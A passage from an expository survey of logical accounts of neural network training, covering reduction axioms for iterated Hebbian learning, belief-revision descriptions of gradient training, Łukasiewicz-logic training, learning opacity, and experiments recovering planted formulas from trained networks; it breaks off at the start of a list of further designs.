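Let Prop*(B) be the set of neurons that B activates after iterated training on A. With ∪ for the union of two sets and ∩ for their overlap, Schultz Kisby and colleagues prove that

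Prop*(B) = Prop(B ∪ (Prop(A) ∩ Reach(Prop(A) ∩ Prop(B))))

Everything on the right refers to the network before training. For A = eagle and B = penguin, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Prop(eagle) is {eagle, bird, flies} and Prop(penguin) is {penguin, bird}, so they overlap in {bird}.
2. Reach(bird) is {bird, flies}.
3. Both of these neurons are in Prop(eagle), so the overlap with Prop(eagle) is again {bird, flies}.
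4. Adding "penguin" gives {penguin, bird, flies}. Propagating this set in the old network adds nothing, so it is the answer.

This agrees with the last row of the table. The equation also gives the right result for the orca network, if one adds connections of weight 0 from the inputs to "flies" so that the wiring meets the theorem's conditions. The activity of "orca" and "penguin" overlaps in the black-and-white input, which has a path to the inhibiting hidden neuron. Holding both that neuron and the penguin's inputs on keeps "flies" off. The conclusion is lost, as it should be, because Prop on the right-hand side can lose neurons when its starting set grows.

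The theorem assumes that every neuron connects to every neuron in all later layers, so Reach can be found from the lowest layer in which the activity of the trained pattern A overlaps with that of the input B. Everything that A activates in the layers above that one is added to the activity of B, and the old network then determines which other neurons activate.

### Why the equation holds

Schultz Kisby and colleagues prove the equation by induction over the layers. Their main lemma is that if a neuron in Prop(A) is active in the trained network, so is every neuron in Prop(A) that it connects to. They chose the number of updates so that the strengthened connections would make this true.

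Switching on B in the trained network sends activity upwards through the layers. Below the layer where this activity first enters Prop(A), no active neuron has a strengthened connection, so the trained network behaves exactly like the old one. The neurons where the activity enters Prop(A) are therefore also in the old Prop(B), which explains the overlap Prop(A) ∩ Prop(B) in the equation.

The lemma then applies. Each of these neurons connects to all later neurons, so every later neuron in Prop(A) switches on. This gives the set Prop(A) ∩ Reach(Prop(A) ∩ Prop(B)). The neurons outside Prop(A) have the same incoming weights as before, so they respond as they would in the old network with B and this set both held on. The outer Prop calculates this response.

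If Prop(A) and Prop(B) share no neurons, the extra set is empty and Prop*(B) equals Prop(B), so training on one input has no effect on the other. Different inputs can still activate the same neurons. In the example, "eagle" and "penguin" are separate neurons, but both activate "bird". If "eagle" instead excited "flies" directly with weight 1 and had a weight of 0 to "bird", Prop(eagle) would be {eagle, flies}. This set shares no neurons with {penguin, bird}, so no amount of training on eagles would affect penguins.

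### The reduction axioms

To turn the equation about sets of neurons into logic, Schultz Kisby and colleagues use two operators, T ("typically") and K ("the agent knows"). Each has a counterpart, ⟨T⟩ and ⟨K⟩, related to it as "possibly" is to "necessarily", so TB means NOT ⟨T⟩ NOT B, and KB means NOT ⟨K⟩ NOT B. They define ⟨T⟩B to denote the set Prop(B) and ⟨K⟩B to denote the set Reach(B). AND denotes the overlap of two sets, OR their union, and NOT all the neurons outside a set.

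They then state five axioms, in which ↔ means that both sides denote the same set:

- [A]p ↔ p, if p is an atom
- [A] NOT B ↔ NOT [A]B
- [A](B AND C) ↔ [A]B AND [A]C
- [A]KB ↔ K[A]B
- [A]TB ↔ T([A]B AND (TA OR K(TA OR T[A]B)))

The axiom for K holds because Hebbian learning changes weights but never adds or removes connections. Only the axiom for T describes a real change. In each axiom, [A] is further inside the formula on the right side than on the left. Applying the axioms repeatedly moves [A] inwards until it is in front of an atom, where the first axiom deletes it. This turns any statement about the trained network into a statement about the network before training. For this kind of learning, the network before training therefore already contains all the information about what it will learn from A.

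### Checking the axiom for "typically"

The equation translates directly into a formula, with OR for the union and AND for the overlaps:

[A]⟨T⟩B ↔ ⟨T⟩([A]B OR (⟨T⟩A AND ⟨K⟩(⟨T⟩A AND ⟨T⟩[A]B)))

To obtain an axiom for T, one replaces B with NOT B and negates both sides. Negation turns OR into AND and vice versa, and turns ⟨T⟩ and ⟨K⟩ into T and K. It also turns ⟨T⟩A into NOT ⟨T⟩A, which is the same as T NOT A. The result is

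[A]TB ↔ T([A]B AND (T NOT A OR K(T NOT A OR T[A]B)))

The printed axiom has TA in the two places where the derived axiom has T NOT A. Training the small network on "penguin" strengthens only the connection from "penguin" to "bird", so "penguin" still does not activate "flies". The derived axiom gives this result. Under the same definitions, the printed axiom implies that "penguin" now activates "flies", because it describes the effect of training the network on every neuron except "penguin".

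The printed form is correct under the opposite convention, which assigns to each formula the set of neurons it leaves off. Training on A must still use the neurons that A switches on. Under this convention, AND combines the active neurons of two formulas into one larger set, as it does for Leitgeb and in the 2022 paper. The treatment of conditionals also needs this convention. Schultz Kisby and colleagues write A ⇒ B as the strict implication from TA to B. Under their stated definitions, the implication from T penguin to "bird" fails in the small network even though "penguin" activates "bird", but it holds with the complementary sets. The choice of convention does not affect the central equation, because that equation does not mention formulas.

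### Learning as a change in what is plausible

Schultz Kisby and colleagues interpret the axioms in terms of an agent's beliefs. Iterated Hebbian learning changes what the agent finds typical, T, but not what it knows, K. They therefore call it a "plausibility upgrade", a term logicians use for operations that change how an agent ranks possible situations by plausibility, for example by moving every situation in which A is true ahead of all the others.

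They read the inner part of the last axiom as meaning that either the agent already found A plausible and learns nothing, or it now knows something about its earlier expectations regarding A and B. They admit that this is complicated to state. It is also hard to relate to the network, and the wording of the first alternative depends on the choice between TA and T NOT A. Under either convention, the first alternative covers the neurons outside Prop(A), which learn nothing because their incoming connections do not change.

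The equation seems to explain learning better than this reading does, because someone can use it to work out why the network now believes that penguins fly. The two inputs share "bird", and "flies" comes later in the pattern that training strengthened. Schultz Kisby and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether iterated Hebbian learning matches any of the plausibility upgrades that logicians had already studied. Without such a match, "plausibility upgrade" describes the form of the axioms more than it explains them.

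### Completeness and the base logic

The 2024 paper claims the first completeness theorem for any method of training neural networks. The theorem states that if some set of axioms is complete for K and T, then adding the five reduction axioms gives a complete logic for iterated Hebbian learning. The short proof uses the reduction axioms to translate every formula that contains [A] into an equivalent one without it, so if the extended logic could not prove some valid formula, the original axioms could not prove that formula's translation.

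Nobody has shown that the condition is met. Leitgeb's theorem covers only T. His construction requires adding connections of weight 0 until every neuron connects to all later layers. This doesn't change Prop but does change Reach, so a network built to satisfy requirements about T may violate requirements about K. Schultz Kisby and colleagues mention one law that links the two operators, from KB to TB, and say that it may not be enough. The laws they list for K alone also hold in graphs with loops, so those laws don't depend on the special wiring that the theorem requires.

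The reduction theorem does not depend on any of this. Schultz Kisby and colleagues report that they checked the proofs of the main theorem and its major supporting lemmas with Lean 4, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof. This makes an error in the reasoning very unlikely, which matters given what happened to the axioms of 2022. The check does not cover whether the definitions resemble training in practice.

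### Building networks with guarantees

As in Leitgeb's theorem, completeness guarantees that some network satisfies any consistent set of requirements. With [A] in the language, the requirements can include what should be true after training. Schultz Kisby and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies B as C and continues to do so after learning A. They regard such guarantees as a large part of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended, though they say the idea is at an early stage.

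The qualification "consistent" matters because the equation rules out, for example, a network in which eagles and penguins are birds, birds typically fly, eagles fly, and penguins remain an exception after training on eagles. Both "eagle" and "penguin" activate all the neurons for "bird", so the "bird" neurons are in the overlap. The neurons for "flies" can be reached from the "bird" neurons, since "bird" activates "flies", and they are also in Prop(eagle). The "flies" neurons therefore belong to the extra set, so "penguin" activates them after training.

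This argument does not depend on particular weights or on the number of neurons per concept, and assumes only that neurons need some excitation to fire. Iterated Hebbian training on a typical case always destroys the exceptions that share its category. A designer could learn this from the equation before building anything, which is perhaps the most practical use of the result so far. The result also suggests that this form of learning is poorly suited to a logic meant to allow exceptions.

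### How much depends on the assumptions

In a talk about the 2024 paper, Schultz Kisby and colleagues stressed that sound rules describe all networks of a given architecture and do not explain one network's behaviour. The equation comes closer to such an explanation because one can apply it to a particular network and input, but only if the network and its training meet several conditions.

The proofs require binary neurons and a network without cycles. Schultz Kisby and colleagues call the restriction to binary neurons unrealistic. Removing it would require graded truth values and a new proof, because the lemma about strengthened connections assumes each neuron is either on or off.

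The requirement that every neuron connect to all later layers is also unusual. In most "fully connected" networks, each layer connects only to the next. A small example shows why the theorem needs some such condition. The network has inputs a and d, a hidden neuron b and an output c, all with threshold 1. The weight from a to b is 0.5, the weights from b to c and from d to c are 1, and a has no direct connection to c. Training on a and d together activates c but not b, so it strengthens only the connection from d to c. Afterwards, a alone still activates nothing else. The equation wrongly predicts that a alone activates c, because there is a path from a to c through b.

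The failure depends on the connection from d to c, which skips the hidden layer. If each layer connects fully to the next and to no other, all thresholds are positive, and training switches on only input neurons, then every neuron in Prop(A) beyond the input layer has an active neighbour in the layer just below. The strengthened connections therefore form unbroken paths, and the same reasoning shows that the equation still holds. So the wiring condition may be less of an obstacle than it looks, at least for simple layered networks of threshold units.

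The growth of the weights is harder to set aside, because the proof needs weights large enough to overpower any inhibition. The basic Hebbian rule puts no upper limit on the weights, but other versions, such as Oja's rule, keep them from growing indefinitely. In the small network, "penguin" activates "flies" only if the weight from "bird" to "flies" is at least 4. If a rule kept that weight below 4 and the other weights were unchanged, the network would preserve the exception and the equation would give the wrong answer.

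Stopping early has the same effect. After two updates on "eagle", penguins still do not fly, and the equation does not cover that stage. Schultz Kisby and colleagues note that users often want guarantees at every step of training, not just at a theoretical end point. Such guarantees would require a complete logic for the single update, which they describe as non-trivial. One reason, shown by the failure of No Surprises and Typicality Preservation, is that the effect of a single update depends on the exact weights, which K and T do not express.

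The theorem also describes training on one state. Schultz Kisby and colleagues represent a set of training examples as a single formula, the AND of all the examples. If AND combines active neurons, this switches on all the examples at once, which can give a different result from showing them one at a time. With "eagle" and "penguin" on together, "flies" stays off, so training does not strengthen any connection to it and the exception for penguins survives. Training on the two in turn removes the exception, in either order. Ordinary training presents examples separately or averages their effects, so a sequence of operators such as [eagle][penguin] probably describes it better.

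Finally, the first reduction axiom, that atoms keep their neurons throughout training, is a definition and not a finding. Kisby and colleagues conceded in 2022 that choosing the neurons for each atom is a major unresolved empirical problem, and training can make it worse. In the trained eagle and penguin network, the "flies" neuron switches on for every bird. Someone who labelled the neurons only after training might reasonably call it a second "bird" neuron, and would then find no mistake about penguins in the same network.

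### Work since 2024

Schultz Kisby's list of publications, which dates from autumn 2024 or later, contains no later paper on the subject. It mentions a doctoral thesis in progress and two pieces of software, Argyle and *à la Mode*. Argyle is a collection of network properties with proofs verified in Lean. *À la Mode* is meant to check whether a network satisfies a formula and to build networks that do, but its documentation describes it as limited and still in development, and its code is not formally verified.

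*Open Problems I Like*, a list on Schultz Kisby's website, includes finding the complete logic of Hebbian learning under Oja's rule and relating neural learning to the updates that logicians had already defined. Another problem on the list is how to model supervised learning, in which the training data include the correct answer. An operator [A] pushes a network towards A, whereas supervised training on a pair of A and B should make A ⇒ B true. A network that learned in this way could use "penguins do not fly" as a correction, which the Hebbian rule cannot do.

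The same list includes a complete logic of gradient descent. The Hebbian proofs do not apply to it, because gradient descent can lower weights as well as raise them, and each change depends on an error that the Hebbian rule does not use. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) instead starts from existing theories of how beliefs should change and uses them to describe the training of binary networks.

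## Gradient training described as a sequence of belief changes

During gradient training, a network can lose earlier conclusions while it gains new ones. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) describes this with a theory from logic about how an agent should add and give up beliefs.

### Revision and contraction

The standard theory of belief change, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, Alchourrón and Makinson had worked on changes in legal codes. Gärdenfors had worked on conditionals, and he and Balkenius later treated formulas as states of a neural network.

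AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set, which contains everything that follows logically from its members. Revision adds a sentence and removes old beliefs that conflict with it. Contraction removes a sentence and adds nothing. It may also have to remove other beliefs, because they may imply the sentence. For example, an agent who believes "a" and "if a then b" can't give up "b" without also giving up one of these two. Eight postulates govern each operation.

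| | Revision by A | Contraction by A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result contains all its logical consequences. | The same. |
| 2 | The agent believes A afterwards. | The agent gains no beliefs. |
| 3 | Every resulting belief follows from the old beliefs together with A. | If the agent did not believe A, nothing changes. |
| 4 | If A is consistent with the old beliefs, the agent keeps them all and adds whatever follows from them and A. | The agent no longer believes A, unless A is a logical truth. |
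| 5 | If A is consistent, so is the result. | Adding A again restores every old belief. |
| 6 | Equivalent sentences have the same effect. | The same. |
| 7, 8 | Revising by A AND B equals revising by A and then adding B, if B is consistent with the first result. | Contracting by A AND B keeps whatever survives contraction by A and also contraction by B. If it removes A, it removes everything that contraction by A removes. |

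The postulates allow more than one result. In the example, the agent may drop either "a" or "if a then b". Ranking cases by plausibility settles the choice. A case makes every atom either true or false, and the top-ranked cases are those in which all the agent's beliefs are true. Revising by A selects the most plausible cases in which A is true. Contracting by A keeps the top-ranked cases and adds the most plausible ones in which A is false.

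Full-meet belief change ranks all cases outside the current ones as equally plausible. Dalal's method ranks a case by the number of atoms on which it differs from the nearest current case.

### Why repeated revision needs more postulates

Suppose an agent believes a AND b, then learns NOT a, and then learns a. Full-meet revision discards all old beliefs whenever the new sentence conflicts with them, so the agent believes only NOT a after the first step and only a after the second. It has lost b, although neither new sentence concerned b. AGM permits this because it places no condition on how the ranking after one revision relates to the ranking before it.

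Darwiche and Pearl added four postulates to close this gap:

- If B implies A, learning A and then B gives the same beliefs as learning B alone.
- If B contradicts A, learning A and then B also gives the same beliefs as learning B alone.
- If learning B would lead the agent to believe A, it still does so after the agent has learned A.
- If learning B would not lead the agent to reject A, it still does not after the agent has learned A.

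The second postulate rules out the loss of b. Learning a alone would have left the agent with a AND b, so learning NOT a first must not change that. Lexicographic revision satisfies all four postulates. It moves every case where the new sentence is true ahead of all others and keeps the order within each group. In the example, "a AND b" stays ahead of "a AND NOT b" throughout, so b returns along with a. Other logicians proposed matching postulates for contraction, and an operation called moderate contraction satisfies them.

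These postulates may not apply to learning at all. The economist Giacomo Bonanno distinguishes learning that a sentence is true from supposing that it is, and argues that one can view AGM as a theory of supposing. On that view, there is less reason to expect a physical learning process to obey the postulates.

### Outputs as beliefs

Aravanis considers feedforward networks with yes-or-no inputs and a single output, which counts as 1 if it reaches a cut-off. The hidden neurons may have graded outputs and the weights can take any value, so the account covers networks trained with gradients. Each input neuron corresponds to one logical atom, and the network's belief set consists of everything that is true of all the inputs for which it outputs 1. In the Hebbian proofs, by contrast, a belief was a conditional such as bird ⇒ flies.

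A threshold unit with two inputs, a and b, and weights of 1 illustrates this. With a threshold of 1.5, it accepts only (1, 1), so its formula is a AND b. Its beliefs include a, b, and "a and b have the same value". If training lowers the threshold to 0.5, the unit also accepts (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its formula becomes a OR b. It loses all three beliefs and gains none. A network that accepts more inputs always has fewer beliefs, and one that accepts every input has only logical truths as beliefs.

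No single revision can produce this change. By the fourth postulate, revising by a sentence consistent with a AND b removes no beliefs. Revising by a sentence that contradicts a AND b would exclude (1, 1), which the unit still accepts. The change therefore requires a contraction, whose result depends on the ranking. Under Dalal's ranking, giving up a AND b leads to a OR b, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) each differ from (1, 1) in one atom, while (0, 0) differs in two. Under full-meet contraction, the unit would also accept (0, 0), and its only remaining beliefs would be tautologies. Giving up "a and b have the same value" leads to a OR b under both Dalal's ranking and full-meet contraction.

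Updates that leave the formula unchanged, as many did for the two-of-three neuron, do not appear in the sequence of belief changes.

### The theorem

To compare two belief sets, Aravanis takes the set of inputs on which the two networks give different outputs. For the unit above, this set consists of (1, 0) and (0, 1). He defines a second distance as the smallest number of atoms that differ between an input one network accepts and an input the other accepts. Both versions of the unit accept (1, 1), so this distance is 0 even though the unit changed.

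The theorem concerns training runs that meet a condition on the first kind of distance. If the network at one stage disagrees with a later version about an input, every version before that stage must also disagree with that later version about it. Since outputs are either 0 or 1, the output for each input changes at most once during training.

Aravanis proves that if a run meets this condition, a revision operation and a contraction operation, both compatible with Darwiche and Pearl's approach, can together describe every update. For each update, revising the old belief set by one sentence and then contracting the result by another gives the new belief set.

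The proof constructs the two sentences from the belief sets before and after the update. If the two networks accept some inputs in common, the first sentence describes those inputs and removes all the others. The second is false of exactly the newly accepted inputs, and contracting by it adds them. For the threshold unit, the first sentence is a AND b, which changes nothing, and the second is "a and b have the same value". If the networks accept no inputs in common, revising by the new formula is enough.

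The condition ensures that a single contraction adds all the new inputs. The proof starts from a ranking in which all rejected inputs are equally plausible. Inputs that the network has never accepted remain equally plausible. Under the condition, the network has never accepted any of the new inputs before, so they are all equally plausible.

### What the theorem rules out

An earlier theorem by Aravanis shows that full-meet revision and contraction can describe any single update, without conditions. The same method of choosing the sentences to revise and contract by works for any two functions, whether or not training turns one into the other. The description therefore fits a random sequence of truth tables as well as it fits a training run.

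The newer theorem excludes some sequences, but only because of its condition that each output changes at most once in a run. Any run that meets this condition also meets it in reverse, so the theorem applies equally to a network that gets steadily worse. The condition is also unnecessary if we allow several contractions per update. We can first revise down to the inputs that both networks accept, or to one newly accepted input if they share none, and then add the missing inputs one at a time. This works for any sequence of networks that each accept at least one input, and it uses only operations that satisfy Darwiche and Pearl's postulates. Aravanis cites results showing that the choice of revision method affects whether an agent eventually finds the truth, but it has no such effect here because the sentences in the proof are chosen to lead to the right belief set.

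The condition is a strong claim about training. Over four stages, an input's output can have 16 different histories, and the condition allows 8 of them. Over ten stages, it allows 20 of 1,024. Aravanis acknowledges that nothing guarantees the condition, but writes that it tends to hold in practice and gives two examples.

In the first, a network with 100 hidden neurons learned the formula "at least two of a, b and c are true". It first accepted every input, then moved to a OR b OR c, then to a OR b, and finally to the correct formula. The number of wrong outputs fell from 4 to 3, 2 and 0, and no output that had become correct went wrong again. The second network learned to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones using 30 images of 100 black-or-white pixels, and its accuracy on those images rose from 43 to 97 percent. Aravanis reports that this run met the condition too. But the network's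 belief sets cover all 2^100 possible images, about 10^30, and good behaviour on 30 of them is very weak evidence about the rest.

Even the two-input unit can violate the condition. Suppose it has a graded output with a cut-off of 0.5, starts with weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, and should learn the formula "a". One gradient update with a learning rate of 1 on the example (1, 0), whose correct answer is 1, changes the formula from a AND b to a OR b, so the unit now wrongly accepts (0, 1). A second update, on (0, 1) with the correct answer 0, changes the formula to "a". The output for (0, 1) has gone from 0 to 1 and back to 0. A contraction followed by a revision by "a" still describes the run, even though the condition fails.

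### Prediction or redescription

The two sentences for each update come from the belief set that the update produced, so the theorem cannot predict that belief set. Aravanis suggests that the sentences still act as "epistemic surrogates of the training signal", meaning that they carry the information in the training labels. The first update in the example above can test this, and the next table shows its effect at three learning rates. The weight on b stays at 1 because the example gives no reason to change it.

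| Learning rate | Weight on a | Threshold | New formula | Belief given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.06 | 1.44 | a AND b | none |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 1.19 | a | "if a then b" |
| 1 | 1.62 | 0.88 | a OR b | "a and b have the same value" |

The old belief set and the training example are the same in all three rows, but the unit gives up a different belief in each. The sentences therefore depend on the learning rate as well as the label, and they also depend on the starting weights for the same reason. No rule that uses only the old belief set and the example could predict the next belief set.

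The weights could supply the missing information by ranking rejected inputs according to how far their weighted sums fall short of the threshold. At a threshold of 1.5, (1, 0) and (0, 1) fall short by 0.5 and (0, 0) by 1.5, so lowering only the threshold admits the first two together. Contracting by a AND b under this ranking correctly predicts a OR b. But gradient training also changes the weights, and therefore the ranking, so a predictive theory would also need a law for how the weights change. Aravanis leaves the exact relation between the training data and the sentences to future work.

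Belief change can itself be a learning method that makes predictions. *Iterated Belief Change as Learning*, by Schwind, Inoue and colleagues, presents a classifier that stores a plausibility rank for every possible input. A positive example makes that input and similar ones more plausible, with a smaller effect on less similar inputs. The new ranks depend on the old ranks, the earlier examples and the new example. The paper drops the requirement that the agent fully accept each new piece of information, because that would let a single mislabelled example change the ranks too much. On benchmark data the method slightly outperformed Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier. However, it contains no neural network, so it does not explain how one learns.

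### Training as deduction in Łukasiewicz logic

Another approach keeps the weights in the formulas. *Łukasiewicz Logic with Actions for Neural Networks training* (Leuştean and Macovei, 2025) uses a logic whose truth values range from 0 to 1. NOT x has the value 1 − x, and one form of OR adds two values and caps the sum at 1. If formulas may also multiply a value by a fraction such as 0.3, they define exactly the continuous piecewise linear functions with rational coefficients and values between 0 and 1. A network with rational weights computes such a function if each neuron takes a weighted sum and cuts it off at 0 and 1, so the network corresponds to a formula.

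Leuştean and Macovei add symbols for the actions "start", "train", and "stop", and axioms for moving from one to the next. Under these axioms, the input passes through one layer at a time. After the last layer, the output is compared with the correct answer. If the error exceeds a set tolerance, the weights and biases change and the process starts again. Otherwise, it stops. In their worked example, the output is roughly 0.6, the correct answer is 0.8 and the tolerance is 0.1, so the weights and biases change.

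This system determines the next weights exactly, which Aravanis's theorem is not meant to do. It carries out the gradient calculation inside the deduction, so anyone following the proof does the same arithmetic as the computer. The resulting formula is no easier to read than the network. Even for a trained network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output, the formula is a nested expression full of numerical weights.

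The axioms also keep every weight between 0 and 1. Without negative weights, inputs cannot inhibit a neuron, so the network cannot learn "a AND NOT b". This may partly explain why, in an experiment on separating points in two interlocking crescents, it was less accurate than an ordinary network with the same layers. It classified 89 percent of the test points correctly, compared with 96 percent for the ordinary network.

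The system runs in Lean 4, the proof checker that Schultz Kisby and colleagues also used. Leuştean and Macovei use it to prove, for instance, that a network still updating has not reached its last permitted round of training. The code that records a training run step by step updates only the biases, so it covers a simpler procedure than the paper's gradient training.

### Statements about the next training step

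Hornischer's *Semantics for Non-symbolic Computation* borrows a notation from program verification. A Hoare triple {A} P {B} means that if A is true before program P runs, B is true afterwards. Hornischer replaces the program with one training step. The state consists of the current weights and the sequence of training batches still to come. A and B are finite observations, such as "the network classifies this image correctly". The triple then means that whenever we observe A now, we will observe B after the next step.

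Such a statement is a prediction that can be false. For the two-input unit with a learning rate of 1, A could be "the formula is a AND b, and the next example is (1, 0) with the answer 1", and B could be "the formula is a OR b". This triple is true of the unit above. It is false of a unit with weights of 10 and a threshold of 15, which also has the formula a AND b but keeps it after one update. The triple becomes true for every unit it covers if A also requires both weights to be within 0.05 of 1 and the threshold to be within 0.05 of 1.5.

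Hornischer's framework allows this kind of refinement because it treats the full behaviour of a system as the limit of more and more precise observations. His paper defines the language and connects it to other ways of giving meaning to computations, but it does not derive a triple for any particular network. The reduction axioms for Hebbian learning also link statements about a network before and after training, and they show what such results could look like for a simpler learning rule.

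### The argument that learning is opaque

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, give reasons to doubt that comparable laws exist for gradient training. They distinguish not knowing why a network gives an answer from not understanding how its weights developed, which they call learning opacity. Lack of access cannot explain learning opacity, because researchers can inspect every weight at every step. Stein and Raidl attribute it to three features that training shares with complex natural systems:

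- **Sensitivity to the starting weights.** In one experiment they cite, a network learned when its starting weights came from one random distribution and failed when they came from a similar one.
- **Feedback.** Each weight's change depends on the gradient, which depends on all the other weights, and these keep changing too.
- **Sensitivity to the training data.** In another study, an invisible change to one training image reversed a network's answers on 16 of 30 test images. The order of the examples also matters.

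These features are essential to gradient training, so Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible. The evidence for the first feature is open to dispute, as they acknowledge, because it depends on what counts as a small change in the initial weights.

A logical description can deal with part of the first problem. The refined triple above holds for a range of starting weights, so nobody needs to run training from each one. Different starting points can still lead to different results, but the description can specify where the boundary between those results lies. It can handle the order of examples in the same way, because Hornischer's states include the upcoming batches. In both cases someone still has to prove the triples, and feedback makes that hard for large networks.

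Whether logic can help with feedback depends on finding a coarser level of description that has its own laws. Stein and Raidl consider such descriptions promising. In one of their examples, ecologists can calculate how predator and prey populations rise and fall, although nobody can write a useful equation for each hunt. Formulas could describe training in a similar way if networks with the same formula tended to learn the same thing next. The two-input unit shows that this is not true in general, but it might still hold for most networks in practice. Finding out requires measurements during training, for example of whether networks with different starting weights learn the parts of a formula in the same order.

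## Experiments with networks trained on a known rule

To test whether a method can extract a formula from a trained network, researchers can choose the formula in advance. They generate inputs, label each one using the formula, train a network on the labeled data, and compare the formula they extract with the original. This comparison isn't possible for loan decisions or medical diagnoses, because nobody knows the true rule or whether there is one. Choosing the formula also lets researchers make the task harder gradually, for example by adding one clause (one of the ANDs in a DNF) at a time.

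An extracted formula can look different from the planted one and still be correct, because the two may be equivalent. If the network has not fully learned the planted formula, a method that returns that formula does not capture the network's mistakes.

### Clauses spread over several neurons

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained ordinary networks with one hidden layer on random formulas. Each hidden neuron is a ReLU, which adds a constant, its bias, to the weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A negative bias acts as a threshold. For example, a ReLU with weights of 1 and a bias of −1 computes A AND B, because A + B − 1 is positive only when both inputs are 1.

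In one experiment, the formula paired 16 inputs into eight clauses, such as "x3 AND x11", and the network had 16 hidden neurons. Training spread each clause over several neurons, and different clauses shared some neurons, although one neuron per clause would have been enough.

| Clause | Hidden neurons that detect it |
|---|---|
| x3 AND x11 | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 |
| x9 AND x13 | 0, 6, 8, 14 |
| x5 AND x12 | 6, 8, 9, 10, 15 |

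Adler and colleagues call each set of neurons a code and the whole scheme feature channel coding. When x3 and x11 are both on, all six neurons of their code become active and raise the output. The inputs x3 and x4 belong to different clauses and share only neurons 0 and 4, so together they raise the output much less. Other neurons lower the output. One of them, neuron 3, responds strongly to x3 and x4 together but only weakly to x3 and x11, because the weights from x3 and x11 to it have opposite signs. It therefore cancels the false signal from neurons 0 and 4.

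No neuron in this network stands for a single clause, and neuron 4 is part of the codes for four clauses. Researchers have found similar overlaps in much larger networks, where they do not know the true features. Adler and colleagues hypothesize that training produces overlapping codes simply because there are many more possible overlapping codes than separate ones.

Adler and colleagues inferred the formula from the weights without running the network. For each input, they took the absolute values of its weights to the hidden layer, found the other input whose values correlated with them most closely, and guessed that the two inputs formed a clause. In tests on ten random formulas for each combination of network size and amount of training data, this almost always recovered the whole formula, provided that the network had seen enough examples to make few mistakes. But the method assumes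 that the formula consists of pairs, so it would return pairs whatever the network had learned.

### How many clauses fit

The main experiments used networks with 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons, trained on formulas with four variables per clause. The formulas had 2 to 64 clauses, with ten random formulas for each number of clauses tested and 20,000 training examples per network. In half of the examples, all four variables of some clause were on, along with up to two others, so the formula was true. In the other half, only three variables of the chosen clause were on, again with a few others, and the formula was false, so the network had to distinguish complete clauses from clauses missing one variable.

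At all three sizes, training errors began to accumulate when the number of clauses reached the number of hidden neurons. To find out why, Adler and colleagues counted, for each clause, the hidden neurons that raise the output and have positive weights from all four of the clause's variables. With 64 hidden neurons and four clauses, they found 14 such neurons per clause. These neurons were much more common than in random weights with the same share of positive values. The difference shrank as the number of clauses grew, but remained at 64 clauses.

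A count of positive weights explains the limit. In a network with h hidden neurons, about half raise the output. Each of these has 32 incoming weights, about half of them positive, which gives about 8h positive weights in total. If nearly all the weights were positive, a neuron could not distinguish four variables of one clause from four variables of different clauses. Detecting one clause at one neuron takes four positive weights, so there is room for about 2h detections, or 2h/k per clause if the formula has k clauses. When k equals h, each clause gets about two. With 32 clauses and 32 hidden neurons, the measured average was almost exactly two detections per clause. At all three sizes, errors began to accumulate when the average fell below a level between 1.5 and 2.

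Adler and colleagues conclude that the networks have no other way of storing the formula once the codes no longer fit. The agreement across three sizes makes this plausible, though codes and accuracy could decline together for some other reason as the number of clauses grows. Deleting codes from a trained network while leaving the task unchanged would test this more directly. The limit also depends on the type of formula, since networks can learn many more clauses if each has only two variables.

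All the examples have between four and six variables on. Less than 0.03 percent of the possible inputs do, so the low error applies only to that small part. Counting codes also requires knowing the clauses, so it can confirm that a network has stored a known formula but cannot discover an unknown one.

Another experiment came closer to discovery, although the researchers still knew what pattern to look for. A network with 128 inputs in a row learned to detect whether four neighbouring inputs were on. Adler and colleagues searched its weights for runs of four positive values and found an average of about 13 coding neurons for each position. Using only these codes and the activity of the hidden neurons, they produced the correct, complete list of run positions for 83 percent of the test inputs, although the training labels had only been yes or no. On the yes-or-no question, the codes gave 6.8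 percent false alarms and 7.7 percent misses, compared with 0.7 and 1.7 percent for the network. The network thus used information that the codes leave out, including the neurons that lower the output.

A network can also store the planted formula in a different form. In one case the formula was an AND of eight ORs. The hidden neurons detected pairs in which both variables were off, rather than computing the ORs as Adler and colleagues had expected, and any such pair made the output "no". For two of the ORs, the network had in effect replaced (A OR B) AND (C OR D) with NOT ((NOT A AND NOT B) OR (NOT C AND NOT D)). The two formulas are equivalent, but only the second corresponds to the network's parts.

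### Layers designed to be read

Finding clauses in the weights of an ordinary network is difficult, so some researchers restrict the layers to make the weights represent a formula. The weights still have to be continuous during training, because gradients cannot adjust discrete ones. These researchers usually train with soft versions of AND and OR, then round the weights.

Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, use a layer of AND nodes followed by a layer of OR nodes, which together form a DNF. Each weight of an AND node is between −1 and 1. A positive weight is the estimated probability that the AND requires the input, and the size of a negative weight is the estimated probability that it requires the input's negation. An input with the wrong value multiplies the node's output by 1 minus the size of its weight.

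Suppose a node has weights of 0.80 for "ball", −0.65 for "green" and 0.15 for "heavy". A light ball that is not green fails only the "heavy" condition, so the output is 0.85. A heavy green ball fails only the "not green" condition, so the output is 0.35. Rounding changes the weights to 1, −1 and 0, which gives the formula "ball AND NOT green". The output is then 1 for the first ball and 0 for the second.

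The rounding algorithm starts at the last layer and rounds the largest weights first. It tries each weight at 0 and at 1 (or −1, if the weight is negative) and keeps whichever value gives the lower error on the training data. It then briefly retrains the remaining graded values, such as the cut-offs for continuous inputs, and removes weights the network does not need.

Three other designs use different layers:

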